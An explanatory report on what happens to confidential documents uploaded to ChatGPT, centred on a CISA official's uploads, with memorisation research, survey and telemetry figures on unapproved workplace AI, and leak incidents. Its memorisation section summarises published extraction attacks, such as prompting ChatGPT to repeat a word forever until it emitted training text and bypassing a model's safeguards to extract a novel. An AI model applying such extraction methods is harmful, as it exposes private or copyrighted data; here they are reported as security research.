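Training is slower and more diffuse. A company gathers a very large collection of text and has a model predict each next fragment from the ones before it. After each prediction, software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct fragment a little more likely. OpenAI describes a long first stage of this kind, called pre-training, and a later stage, called post-training, that shapes how the model behaves. Training on the contract, along with a vast amount of other text, slightly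 changes the parameters, but the finished model holds no file that anyone could open.

A contract uploaded in August 2025 could not have affected ChatGPT's answers that afternoon, because OpenAI had already trained the model. It could only have affected a later model, and only if OpenAI selected that chat for training. The company says it first reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, but a filter designed to catch names and phone numbers might miss a contract's ceiling price.

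Uploads may help answer other people's prompts by making a later version of ChatGPT slightly better at tasks such as summarising contracts. A stranger could receive the contents of a particular uploaded contract only if the model had memorised them.

### How much do models memorise?

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to memorise passages they had seen many times. Longer prompts also led to more exact completions, with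 the largest model completing 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of the original text and 65% when given 450.

The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with passages that occurred many times in the training data, so those percentages are less alarming than they look for someone who has uploaded a contract. They estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of the collection as a whole. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured the effect of repetition by letting models write freely. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data came out about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. Removing duplicates therefore helps protect privacy, and OpenAI (2025) lists it among the steps it takes in preparing training data.

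More recent experiments give a cleaner test by deliberately planting text in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with invented biographies and other passages mixed in at known frequencies. Models trained on the larger collection memorized a passage less well, even when it appeared the same number of times. In six further models, they inserted the text at different stages of training and found that a model could forget it if training continued without more copies. A contract that appears once, early in a very long training run, is therefore close to the hardest case to recover.

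A rough calculation points the same way. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. If its capacity follows the same rule, the average share is

8 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

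The officer's 20-page contract might run to 10,000 tokens, so its share of the model's capacity would be about 20 bits, normally enough for two or three characters of plain text. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from much smaller models and OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models. But the order of magnitude indicates that a model has no room to store most of what it reads.

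Models memorise very unevenly, so an average can mislead. Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that most models had not memorised most of the books they tested. Yet Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to produce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. Commercial safeguards do not reliably prevent such extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues tried to extract the same novel from four commercial systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of it almost word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% without any bypass. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%. But Harry Potter is copied and quoted all over the internet, unlike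 a contract that was never public.

One reason the risk for a contract isn't zero is that a document that appears only once in the training data can contain the same string many times. Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got an early OpenAI model, GPT-2, to reproduce strings of random-looking characters that each occurred in only one training document, but at least ten times within it. In a government contract, the supplier's name or a project number may appear at the top of every page, so a model is more likely to memorize a short detail like that than a paragraph about security requirements.

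The other is that chats may enter training at a stage that uses less data. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT improves by "further training" on conversations. If this happens in post-training, the dataset is probably much smaller than the one used in pre-training. The Hubble experiments suggest that a single contract would then have more influence on the model. OpenAI does not publish enough about the process for outsiders to estimate how much more.

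An attacker trying to extract a secret contract from a model would also have no way of telling a remembered price from an invented one. A model may well recite standard contract clauses, because they appear in thousands of public documents. The attacker could start a prompt with one of these clauses, hoping the model would fill in the price that came next, and it would probably produce one. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200. They asked it to repeat one word forever, which it did until it broke off into other text. They recognised the passages by finding them on the public web, a check that doesn't work for a secret contract.

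Together, the experiments indicate that even if OpenAI trained on an uploaded contract, another user would be very unlikely to get the contract from ChatGPT. No public experiment has tested this on real uploads, because only OpenAI knows which chats it trained on.

### Easier ways for the contract to get out

Someone who wanted the officer's contract would do better to go after the stored copy. The simplest method is to break into the account, since anyone who logs in can read the chat history. In 2023 the security company Group-IB reported finding ChatGPT passwords in data stolen from more than 100,000 infected devices. A second login step, such as a code on the user's phone, makes a stolen password less useful. An employer can require this step for work accounts but usually not for personal ones.

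A mistake or breach at OpenAI can also expose user data. On March 20, 2023, a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation if both users were active at about the same time. The leak did not involve training. In November 2025, the company disclosed that an attacker had taken names and email addresses of some of its business developers from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. That breach did not expose chats, but it showed that data can leak from a supplier the user has never heard of.

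Users sometimes publish chats without quite meaning to. ChatGPT can create a link for sharing a conversation, and for a while in 2025 consumers could also tick a box that let search engines find it. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google had listed nearly 4,500 such conversations, some of them very personal. OpenAI withdrew the option within days. This happened in the same weeks as the CISA uploads, though nobody has suggested that Gottumukkala shared a link. Shared links still exist, and anyone who receives one can pass it on.

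Courts and governments can also demand chats. OpenAI's consumer policies, in 2025 and now, allow it to give data to authorities and other third parties when the law requires it. In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised logs in the publishers' lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI said that month that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so the CISA chats were too recent to be in it. The people whose chats were in it had no part in the dispute. The publishers received the logs under a protective order that limits how they may use them, so the exposure is much narrower than that from a public link.

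### The same contract in three accounts

The table shows what happens to the officer's FOUO contract in three accounts. The first is a consumer account with default settings, and the second is a consumer account in which the officer turned training off before the upload. The third is a ChatGPT Business account, a plan called Team until late August 2025. The table describes the rules as of late 2026, except where a row gives a date.

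| Step | Consumer account, default settings | Consumer account, training off | Business account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | Encrypted on the way, readable by OpenAI on arrival | Same | Same |
| Storage | Until the user deletes it | Same | Until the user deletes it, though the employer's administrators may also be able to export or delete it |
| Use by OpenAI | Running the service, safety, support, legal matters and improving models | Same, without improving models | Providing the service, obeying the law, enforcing policies and preventing abuse |
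| Training | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed unless the employer agrees |
| Deletion | Within 30 days, except for de-identified copies and legal or security needs | Within 30 days, except for legal or security needs | Same as with training off |
| If deleted between mid-May and late September 2025 | OpenAI had to keep a copy of the chat | Same | Same on Team, but not on Enterprise or Edu |
| Shared link | Opens for anyone who has it | Same | Opens only for colleagues in the same workspace |
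| Legal demand | OpenAI may disclose the contents | Same | OpenAI may disclose them but must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first |

Switching training off removes only the risk that Politico described, which the experiments suggest is the smallest in the table, and one reason for staff to read the file. Someone who stole the password would still find the contract in the chat history, and the court order applied regardless of the setting.

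The business account gives the employer more protection, mainly because the employer becomes a party to a contract. In the version of its business terms dated May 1, 2025, OpenAI agreed not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services without their explicit consent. It also accepted duties of confidentiality, which require the warning about legal demands if the uploaded contract counts as confidential information. The restriction on links is technical, and an outsider who opens one lands on the ChatGPT home page, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. The employer still has to trust OpenAI to store the file safely, and in summer 2025 the court order applied to a small company on the Team plan just as it did to a consumer. The order did not cover larger customers on the Enterprise plan, who can also choose how long OpenAI keeps their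 chats, with a minimum of 90 days according to OpenAI.

The phrase "the public version of ChatGPT" suggests that the CISA documents fall under one of the first two columns, but nobody has said which. The "DHS controls" that the agency's spokeswoman mentioned could have included turning off training, which takes a few seconds in the settings.

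## How common is unapproved AI use at work?

ITPro supported its experts' warnings with two figures from one survey by BlackFog (2026), a company that sells software to stop data theft. ITPro reported that 49% of workers had used AI tools at work without approval, and that 69% of C-suite members (top executives) were happy to put speed before privacy. BlackFog announced the results on January 27, the day Politico published its story about Gottumukkala.

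### The two BlackFog figures

In November 2025, Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees for BlackFog, half in the UK and half in the US, all at companies with more than 500 employees. Of all 2,000 respondents, 49%, or about 980 people, reported using AI tools that their employer had not approved. ITPro described the respondents only as "workers", without mentioning that the survey was limited to large companies in two countries.

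BlackFog's announcement does not include the wording of the question, so someone who tried an unapproved chatbot once may count the same as someone who uses one every day. It is also unclear how respondents classified free versions of company-approved tools, which 34% admitted using. An employee whose company pays for ChatGPT Enterprise, but who prefers a free personal account, could reasonably answer either yes or no to a question about unsanctioned tools. The combined share could be anywhere from 49% to 83%, depending on how many of the 34% are already in the 49%.

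The second figure measures an attitude. BlackFog reported that 69% of respondents at president or C-suite level believed speed "trumps privacy or security", compared with 37% in administrative roles. ITPro introduced the figure by saying that research shows leaders "engaging in" shadow AI, but respondents' opinions don't establish whether they use unapproved tools.

The opinion may also have been more limited than it sounds. BlackFog reported separately that 60% of all respondents thought unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. The 69% could be the executives' answer to that same question, in which case they were accepting the risk on that condition. It is unclear from the announcement whether this is so.

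### A share of staff or a share of users

Much of the confusion about shadow AI comes from comparing percentages of different groups. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 500 use AI for work, and 245 of those use tools the company has not approved. The security team could truthfully report that 49% of AI users use unapproved tools (245 ÷ 500) or that 24.5% of staff do (245 ÷ 1,000). A journalist who reports the first figure as 49% of staff makes the practice look twice as common as it is.

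BlackFog's 49% is already a share of all respondents, so it does not need to be halved. But 86% of its respondents used AI for work at least once a week, a much higher share than among workers in general. In August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI at work a few times a week or more, and 53% used it at least a few times a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on which the polling company Gallup tracks adoption. Gallup draws its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the national workforce, which makes its figures the best available for the US. It does not report whether employers had approved the tools.

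The gap was wider in November 2025, when Sapio ran BlackFog's survey. Kemp's Gallup article, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports that 46% of employed Americans used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a second representative survey, covering US adults aged 18 to 64, which found that 40.7% of employed people used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Because people who use unapproved AI tools cannot outnumber people who use AI, BlackFog's 49% cannot hold for the US workforce as a whole, even if it is accurate for the people Sapio questioned.

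Large companies employ more office staff with computers and software budgets, which probably explains part of the difference. Respondents may also have been unusually keen on technology, as BlackFog did not explain in the announcement how Sapio found them. With 2,000 people, chance would shift a result by only about two percentage points, so the make-up of the sample matters far more than its size.

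### What other surveys found

The most useful comparison for CISA is the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of professionals, in which 34% admitted using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. Among government professionals, the share was about 27% (Butler, 2026, *Shadow AI in government*). The institute's parent company sells software to lawyers, accountants and government agencies, so it benefits if agencies buy approved AI tools, but detecting unapproved ones is not its main business. Butler does not give the size of the government sample or the share of those officials who use AI at all. The lower figure could therefore mean that officials follow the rules more closely, that agencies block more tools, or that fewer officials use AI.

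A survey with a result close to BlackFog's has a more obvious problem. Censuswide questioned 2,001 British and American employees in March 2026 for TrustedTech, a reseller of Microsoft products, and 48% said they used unapproved AI tools at work. TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* splits this into 65% of senior decision-makers and 31% of the people below them. The overall figure is exactly halfway between the two, which means that decision-makers made up about half of the sample. Few companies have a manager for every subordinate. If decision-makers were 20% of the workforce, the same answers would give

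0.20 × 65% + 0.80 × 31% ≈ 38%,

and if they were 10%, the result would be about 34%, the same as Thomson Reuters found among professionals.

Surveys with higher figures often asked about something broader. Resume Now, a careers website, surveyed 1,020 employees in May 2026 and found that 76% had used "personally sourced" AI tools for work, according to Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026). But 52% also said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Many of them may have chosen a tool themselves because nobody had told them which to use. In those cases, the employer had neither approved the tool nor objected to it, and some small firms have no IT staff who could object.

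The same article gives 52% for unapproved tools, from research commissioned by the identity-security company Okta. Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reported that half of workers used unapproved tools every month, and TechRadar set BlackFog's result beside a figure of 59% from Cybernews, a security news site. The highest figure in this group comes from Udinmwen (2026), who wrote in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* that two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using *banned* AI tools. Unapproved tools include banned ones and may also include tools the employer has never considered, so within one workforce, the share using banned tools should be no higher than the share using unapproved ones. The higher figure for banned tools suggests that the choice of respondents and the phrasing of the question can move these results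 by 15 or 20 points.

The agreement between surveys at around 50% is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Several companies with products to sell surveyed groups that included many office workers and heavy AI users, and they got similar results. None has shown that these results apply to other workers.

### What monitoring software records

Security companies can also count use directly through telemetry, the usage records that software collects automatically. Telemetry does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but its main weakness is that it covers only the companies that buy the software and the devices it can monitor.

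The largest published dataset comes from Paterson's company, Harmonic Security, which released it twelve days before the Politico story. *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) analyses 22,458,240 prompts and file uploads that US and UK employees of Harmonic's customers sent to 665 AI tools during 2025. It does not give the number of companies or employees. A browser extension recorded the prompts, according to SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI*, an article on an earlier Harmonic study. Such an extension would miss anything an employee typed into an app on a personal phone.

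Harmonic detected 579,113 instances of sensitive data, or about 2.6% of the total. Harmonic counted text as sensitive if it fell into one of the company's categories, the largest of which were code (26.5% of the instances), legal discourse (22.3%) and material about mergers and acquisitions (12.6%). These categories are broad enough that a lawyer's question about a public court ruling may count as legal discourse, and Harmonic notes that a short piece of code may be routine. Nobody checked whether each instance contained a secret, so the 2.6% is best read as the share of prompts that might be worth reviewing.

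Most of the sensitive instances counted in Harmonic's study of shadow AI may have been authorised. Harmonic traced 98,034 of them, or 16.9%, to free personal accounts, which is about one in every 229 of all prompts and uploads in the study. The other 83% includes sensitive text that employees put into tools their companies had bought for them, and Harmonic says that approved legal data in Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, "could be fine". The 83% may also include some paid personal accounts, and Harmonic tracked account types for only five major providers, so 16.9% is not a full count of unapproved use. It also doesn't measure the share of staff who use unapproved AI, because a few heavy users could have sent most of the prompts from free accounts.

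Harmonic gives two different versions of its 90% figure. It first says that employees at more than 90% of organisations use AI tools, mostly through personal accounts. Later, summarising the MIT research it relies on, it says that more than 90% of employees regularly use personal AI tools for work. A company of 10,000 would count towards the first figure if one employee used a chatbot, whereas reaching the second would take more than 9,000 employees.

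Uploaded files are more likely than typed prompts to contain sensitive information, which matters for the CISA case because the director reportedly uploaded documents. In a sample from April to June 2025, Harmonic Security found sensitive information in 22% of 20,000 files but in only 4.37% of a million prompts. For this sample, the sensitive information it listed was source code, passwords and similar credentials, proprietary algorithms, merger documents, customer or employee records, and internal financial data. A combined rate for prompts and files, like the 2.6%, doesn't show this difference.

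Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) gave the share of risky prompts in Harmonic's data as 8.5%, and Harmonic's later figures are 4.37% and 2.6%. The drop may not reflect a real decline, because the mix of tools affects the rate. The full-year data include about 6.2 million prompts to translation and design tools, which seldom contained anything sensitive. Without them, the rate for 2025 would be about 3.5%. Changes in Harmonic's customers or its detection rules could account for more of the drop.

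### Three other sets of network data

Netskope's 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* found that 47% of people who used generative AI used personal AI apps, and 62% used accounts that their organisation managed. The figures add up to more than 100% because 9% of users switched between the two. Netskope, which sells software that inspects companies' web traffic, used anonymised records from millions of users worldwide between October 2024 and October 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026).

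The 47% is a share of AI users, so it doesn't independently confirm BlackFog's 49%, despite the similar numbers. Electronics Media reported that only 15% of workers in Netskope's data used generative AI in a given month, and 47% of that 15% is about 7% of workers. In the earlier example of a 1,000-person company, these figures would mean that 150 staff use AI and about 70 of them have personal accounts.

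Netskope also counted an average of 223 data policy violations per organisation each month, out of about 18,000 prompts. The main types were source code (42%), regulated data such as health or financial records (32%) and intellectual property, which Netskope says includes contracts (16%). A violation means that someone broke a rule the organisation had set, so organisations with stricter rules record more violations. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data rules for AI apps. Netskope concludes that the true number is higher, which is likely, though its count also includes attempts that the software may have stopped.

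A third company's data show a similar share of activity on unapproved accounts. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses records from LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai bought. About 30% of employees at LayerX's customers wrote an AI prompt in a month, twice Netskope's figure, and 47% of AI conversations took place under personal identities. In other conversations, employees signed in with a work email address but had only a personal subscription. These make up 14.4% of all conversations according to the report's text, but 14.4% of conversations under corporate identities according to its chart. If the chart is right, they add about 8 percentage points, which brings the share of conversations outside a company licence to roughly 55%.

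That figure is a share of conversations, so it can't be read as a share of people. The average user in LayerX's data had 36 conversations, but the most active 5% had at least 144 each. If those users prefer their own subscriptions, a small number of them could account for much of the conversation total on personal accounts.

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* has the highest figures from monitoring. It classed 45% of employees as regular users of AI on corporate devices, "authorized or not", and found that 67% of users did so through non-corporate accounts, according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Together, these figures imply that about 30% of employees use AI through accounts their employer does not run. Mimecast, Wearn's employer, adds that the 45% was up from 15% a year earlier. Verdict then reported that the share of employees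 using shadow AI had risen from 15% to 45%, but those figures include authorised use.

### Why the figures disagree

Surveys and telemetry measure different things. Survey respondents have to know whether a tool is approved, and many cannot. Only 26% of US employees told Gallup in August 2026 that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Some people will report an approved tool as unapproved because nobody announced the approval, which inflates estimates of unapproved use. Others will assume that a popular chatbot is allowed, and people who fear punishment may deny using unapproved tools, both of which lower the estimates. No survey described here compared its answers with the same employees' usage records.

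Monitoring software can identify which account someone used, but usually not whether the use was permitted. If Gottumukkala had signed in to ChatGPT with a personal email address, Netskope or LayerX would have counted that as personal use, even though he had an authorised exception. An employee who put forbidden data into the company's own chatbot would be counted under corporate use. Personal account use is still a reasonable proxy for shadow AI in an ordinary company, where few people have exceptions. It is least reliable for approved services, because a company may approve "ChatGPT" and mean only the business edition, while staff think the approval covers any account.

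The observed companies are also customers of the firms that publish the data. They may have fewer personal accounts than average, because they care enough about security to buy monitoring software and have often bought business chatbots. Or they may have more, if they bought the software after discovering a problem. Monitoring could also drive some use onto phones, where the vendor does not see it. Nobody outside the vendors can tell which effect is larger.

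The table converts the main figures to shares of all staff where the published data allow it.

| Source | Who or what was counted | Published figure | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackFog | Staff of large UK and US companies who reported using unsanctioned tools | 49% of respondents | 49% |
| TrustedTech | UK and US employees who reported using unapproved tools | 48% of respondents | 34–38%, if decision-makers are 10–20% of staff |
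| Butler | Professionals who reported using unsanctioned tools | 34%, or 27% in government | The same, for professionals only |
| National Law Review, on Verizon | AI users with non-corporate accounts on work devices | 67% of AI users | 30% |
| Netskope | AI users with personal apps on monitored networks | 47% of AI users | 7% in a month |
| Akamai | Conversations under personal identities | 47% of conversations | Unknown |
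| Harmonic Security | Sensitive data sent through free personal accounts | 16.9% of sensitive instances | Unknown |

A rough estimate for the US workforce can combine Gallup's random sample with the vendors' shares of AI users. If between 47% and 67% of AI users have accounts that their employer does not manage, and 53% of employees use AI at least a few times a year, then

0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 25% and 0.53 × 0.67 ≈ 36%.

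For the 32% who use AI a few times a week or more, the same calculation gives 15% to 21%. The estimate assumes that companies with monitoring software resemble other companies and that personal accounts are unapproved, and both assumptions could be quite wrong. Still, the result is close to the Thomson Reuters figure.

The evidence therefore suggests that about a quarter to a third of US employees use unapproved AI at least occasionally. Among office staff at large companies, up to half is plausible. Netskope's 7% suggests the general figure could be much lower in any given month. ITPro's "nearly half" is at the top of the range and fits a large company's head office better than a retail chain.

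### Is it rising?

AI use at work is rising. In August 2025, 45% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year and 23% used it a few times a week or more, according to *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp). A year later the shares were 53% and 32%. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say AI has cut the time they spend searching and writing, which gives them a reason to keep using it.

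Unapproved use has probably grown more slowly than that. In Netskope's data, the share of AI users with personal apps fell from 78% to 47% in a year as companies bought managed accounts. Over the same year the number of AI users tripled. The number of people using personal apps would then have changed by a factor of

3 × 47 ÷ 78 ≈ 1.8.

So personal accounts made up a smaller share of AI use, even though about 80% more people were using them. A security team that looks only at that share will think the problem is shrinking when it has more personal accounts to worry about.

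Surveys are little help in judging the trend, because BlackFog (49% in November 2025), TrustedTech (48% in March 2026) and Hale ("half" in October) asked different people different questions. Verizon found that shadow AI accounted for four times as large a share of the accidental or careless insider actions it detected as it had a year earlier. That increase could reflect growing use, companies having started to look for it, or both. The number of people using unapproved tools has most likely risen since 2025. It is harder to say whether it kept rising through the second half of 2026, as more employers supplied their own tools.

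### Do leaders do it more than others?

TrustedTech's survey is the best evidence here because it asked people at each level what they did. In it, 73% of C-suite respondents said they used unapproved AI tools, compared with 36% of entry-level employees. TrustedTech writes that use rises "almost perfectly" with seniority, but its figures contradict this at the lower end. Employees below the decision-makers averaged 31%, so some group above entry level must have used unapproved tools less than entry-level employees did.

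The gap between executives (73%) and entry-level staff (36%) is too large to dismiss, but executives may simply use AI of every kind more often, including approved tools. If 90% of executives and 45% of entry-level staff used AI, for example, about 80% of the AI users in each group would be using unapproved tools. TrustedTech does not report the rate of unapproved use among AI users in each group, which would test this explanation. It also does not say how many C-suite executives responded, and it sells help with setting up Microsoft's Copilot, which it recommends as part of the remedy.

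A second survey reporting the same result is probably not independent evidence. According to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), the monitoring company Teramind found that 69% of senior leaders put speed before security, against 37% of frontline staff. These figures are identical to BlackFog's. The article describes Teramind's study as a survey of 300 security leaders, who could not have supplied the opinions of frontline staff, so either Teramind or the journalist seems to have reused BlackFog's result. The article also cites BlackFog separately for a "similar pattern", in which 69% of top executives were comfortable with their *staff* using unsanctioned AI, but BlackFog's announcement does not contain that claim.

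Leaders probably use unapproved tools more than junior staff, though the evidence is one survey by a company with a stake in the results. Their reasons may differ too. Of the decision-makers Censuswide questioned, 24% said they used unapproved tools because they worried that their organisation would see how often they used AI and that this could harm their careers. Gottumukkala does not fit that pattern, because he asked openly for ChatGPT.

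## What harm has been traced to it?

ITPro reported "no serious ramifications" from the CISA uploads. It published that within a week of Politico's report, and DHS has never released its review, so the statement can only mean that no serious consequences had become public. It is also compatible with what Wearn told ITPro for the same article, that the risk of putting internal documents into a public AI model is "straightforward but serious", since a risky act often turns out fine.

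"Harm" can also mean several things here, which form a rough scale: a broken rule, data disclosed to a provider, data reaching a third party, and measurable damage. If a procurement officer pastes a supplier's confidential price into a personal chatbot account, the officer has broken the employer's rule and disclosed the price to the chatbot's provider, but nobody has lost anything yet. It is worse if a rival supplier obtains the price, and worse still if the rival uses it to win the next contract. Damage can also occur without a third party seeing the data, because the employer may still spend heavily on lawyers and investigators.

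### Pentagon staff and DeepSeek

Paterson cites the use of DeepSeek at the Pentagon as a precedent for the CISA case, and Bloomberg's original report supports the example. According to the full text, published in The Star as *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), employees connected their work computers to Chinese servers for at least two days. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block the site late on January 28, 2025, after defence officials raised concerns, but some employees could still access it the next day.

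Bloomberg did not report what staff had typed into the site or whether anyone had entered a sensitive document. The Pentagon's IT experts were still trying to find out how much employees had used it. In February, Senator Budd (2025) asked the department's chief information officer how this use had affected national security.

It is unclear how many of the users broke a rule. The Air Force prohibited staff from putting sensitive information into commercial generative AI without approval, and the Navy had guidance against using open-source AI for official work, but the Army had discouraged outright bans. Meanwhile, thousands of personnel were using DeepSeek's model through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that does not connect them directly to Chinese servers, according to its founder.

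The Pentagon case supports Paterson's general point that staff at a security-conscious organisation will try a popular tool before the security team reacts. It is a poor match for the CISA uploads, in which someone with permission reportedly put marked documents into a chatbot. The Pentagon case is worrying mainly because the provider was DeepSeek, whose privacy policy said that it stored user data in China under Chinese law. For a defence department, disclosure to that provider could be as bad as disclosure to an adversary. Mezha (2025), a Ukrainian technology site, reported that researchers at the security company Wiz also found confidential information leaking from a DeepSeek database at about that time. It did not report that any of the information came from the Pentagon.

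### Samsung's three leaks

Samsung Electronics allowed ChatGPT in its semiconductor business on March 11, 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 768*. *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023) reported on March 30 that three leaks had already occurred. According to CIO Dive, one employee pasted in faulty source code from a program that downloads measurement data and asked for a fix, another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it, and a third turned a phone recording of a meeting into text and asked for minutes.

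Samsung found the leaks itself, but how it did so is not publicly known. The company had just permitted ChatGPT, so the mistake was putting confidential data into an approved tool, which is most likely what happened at CISA too.

Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 English words. On May 1 it told staff in one of its biggest divisions that it was banning generative AI tools. It did so because it feared that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve and delete, and that other users might see it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023). The company later told employees that the ban was temporary, according to Fortune (2023). In this case, the best known of its kind, the disclosure to OpenAI is documented, but no competitor is known to have obtained the code or the minutes.

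### A spreadsheet of flood victims

A case from Australia is much better documented, because the agency had to explain it to the people affected. The NSW Reconstruction Authority, a state agency in New South Wales, runs a programme that buys back, rebuilds or raises flood-prone homes. Between March 12 and 15, 2025, a temporary staff member uploaded an Excel spreadsheet about the programme's applicants to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised.

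The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* describes the file as having ten columns and more than 12,000 rows, with information about 2,031 people. It included names, addresses, dates of birth and some sensitive health information, but no bank details or passport numbers. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported that the agency disclosed the upload only in October, almost seven months later, and first estimated that it affected up to 3,000 people. The agency commissioned a review of how it had identified and managed the breach, but its public summary leaves out how it found the upload.

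The NSW Reconstruction Authority said in its first notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, that it could not rule out that the information had become public. It later reported no evidence that anyone had published the data or that a third party had accessed it. The state's cybersecurity office was monitoring the internet and the dark web, which is a reasonable way to find a published file but would not detect someone who had obtained the spreadsheet through a stolen ChatGPT password and kept it private.

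The upload still led the agency to hire forensic analysts, pay for identity support and counselling referrals, and apologise to flood victims for the distress. The agency has not published how much it spent.

### A bank's customers

On May 5, 2026, Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, learned that someone had handled customer information in an unauthorised AI application. Its parent company, CB Financial Services (2026), reported the incident to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in a filing that listed names, social security numbers and dates of birth among the data. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, writes that the person responsible was "presumably" an employee. The bank did not publicly identify the application, say how many customers were affected or explain how it learned of the incident.

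*Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for ‘Shadow AI’* (2026) calls CB Financial Services' report the first SEC filing of its type over shadow AI. Companies must file one when they judge a cybersecurity incident "material", meaning important to investors. The bank based that judgement on the amount and sensitivity of the data, and reported no disruption to accounts or payments. It expected no material financial impact, according to Quartr's *CB Financial Services (CBFV) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), but it made that forecast before it could know whether customers would sue. Wilson Sonsini lists class actions among the risks, along with federal banking guidance and state laws on notifying victims.

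### When disclosure is already a breach

Several of these organisations called the upload itself a data breach. The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explained in *Caution* (2024) that when an employee enters personal data into a chatbot, the provider may gain access to data it has no right to see. In one case reported to the regulator, a family doctor's assistant entered patients' information into a program based on ChatGPT, according to Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024). The city of Eindhoven also reported a data leak after its employees put citizens' and colleagues' data into public AI tools. Westhoeve's *AI in the Workplace* (2026) describes the leak's scope and impact as unclear.

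A headline about a "leak" to ChatGPT may therefore not mean that a stranger has the data. The table places each case on the four-outcome scale.

| Case | Rule broken | Data disclosed to provider | Data reached a third party | Measurable damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | Probably a data rule, since Samsung allowed the tool | Yes | Not known | None reported |
| Dutch doctor's practice, by August 2024 | Probably privacy law | Yes | Not known | None reported |
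| Pentagon, January 2025 | Depends on the service and on what staff entered | Staff connected, but what they entered is unknown | Not known | None reported |
| New South Wales, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | No evidence after monitoring | Cost of the investigation and support, amount unpublished |
| CISA, summer 2025 | Probably, depending on the terms of the exception | Apparently | Not known | None reported, but the DHS review is unpublished |
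| Eindhoven, reported by February 2026 | Probably privacy law | Yes | Not known | Unclear |
| Community Bank, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not known | No material financial impact expected |

In most of the cases, the second outcome is reasonably certain. No outside recipient is known in any of them, and the only clear damage, in New South Wales, came from responding to the upload.

### IBM's breach figures

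A few cases cannot show what shadow AI costs employers in general. The figures vendors most often quote for that cost come from IBM's annual study of data breaches. For the newest edition, the Ponemon Institute researched 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM sponsored and analysed the research (IBM, 2026). IBM sells security products, including some that the study associates with lower costs.

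Of these organisations, 43% reported a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. (The $6 million in some headlines is for breaches in which attackers used AI, which is a separate subject.)

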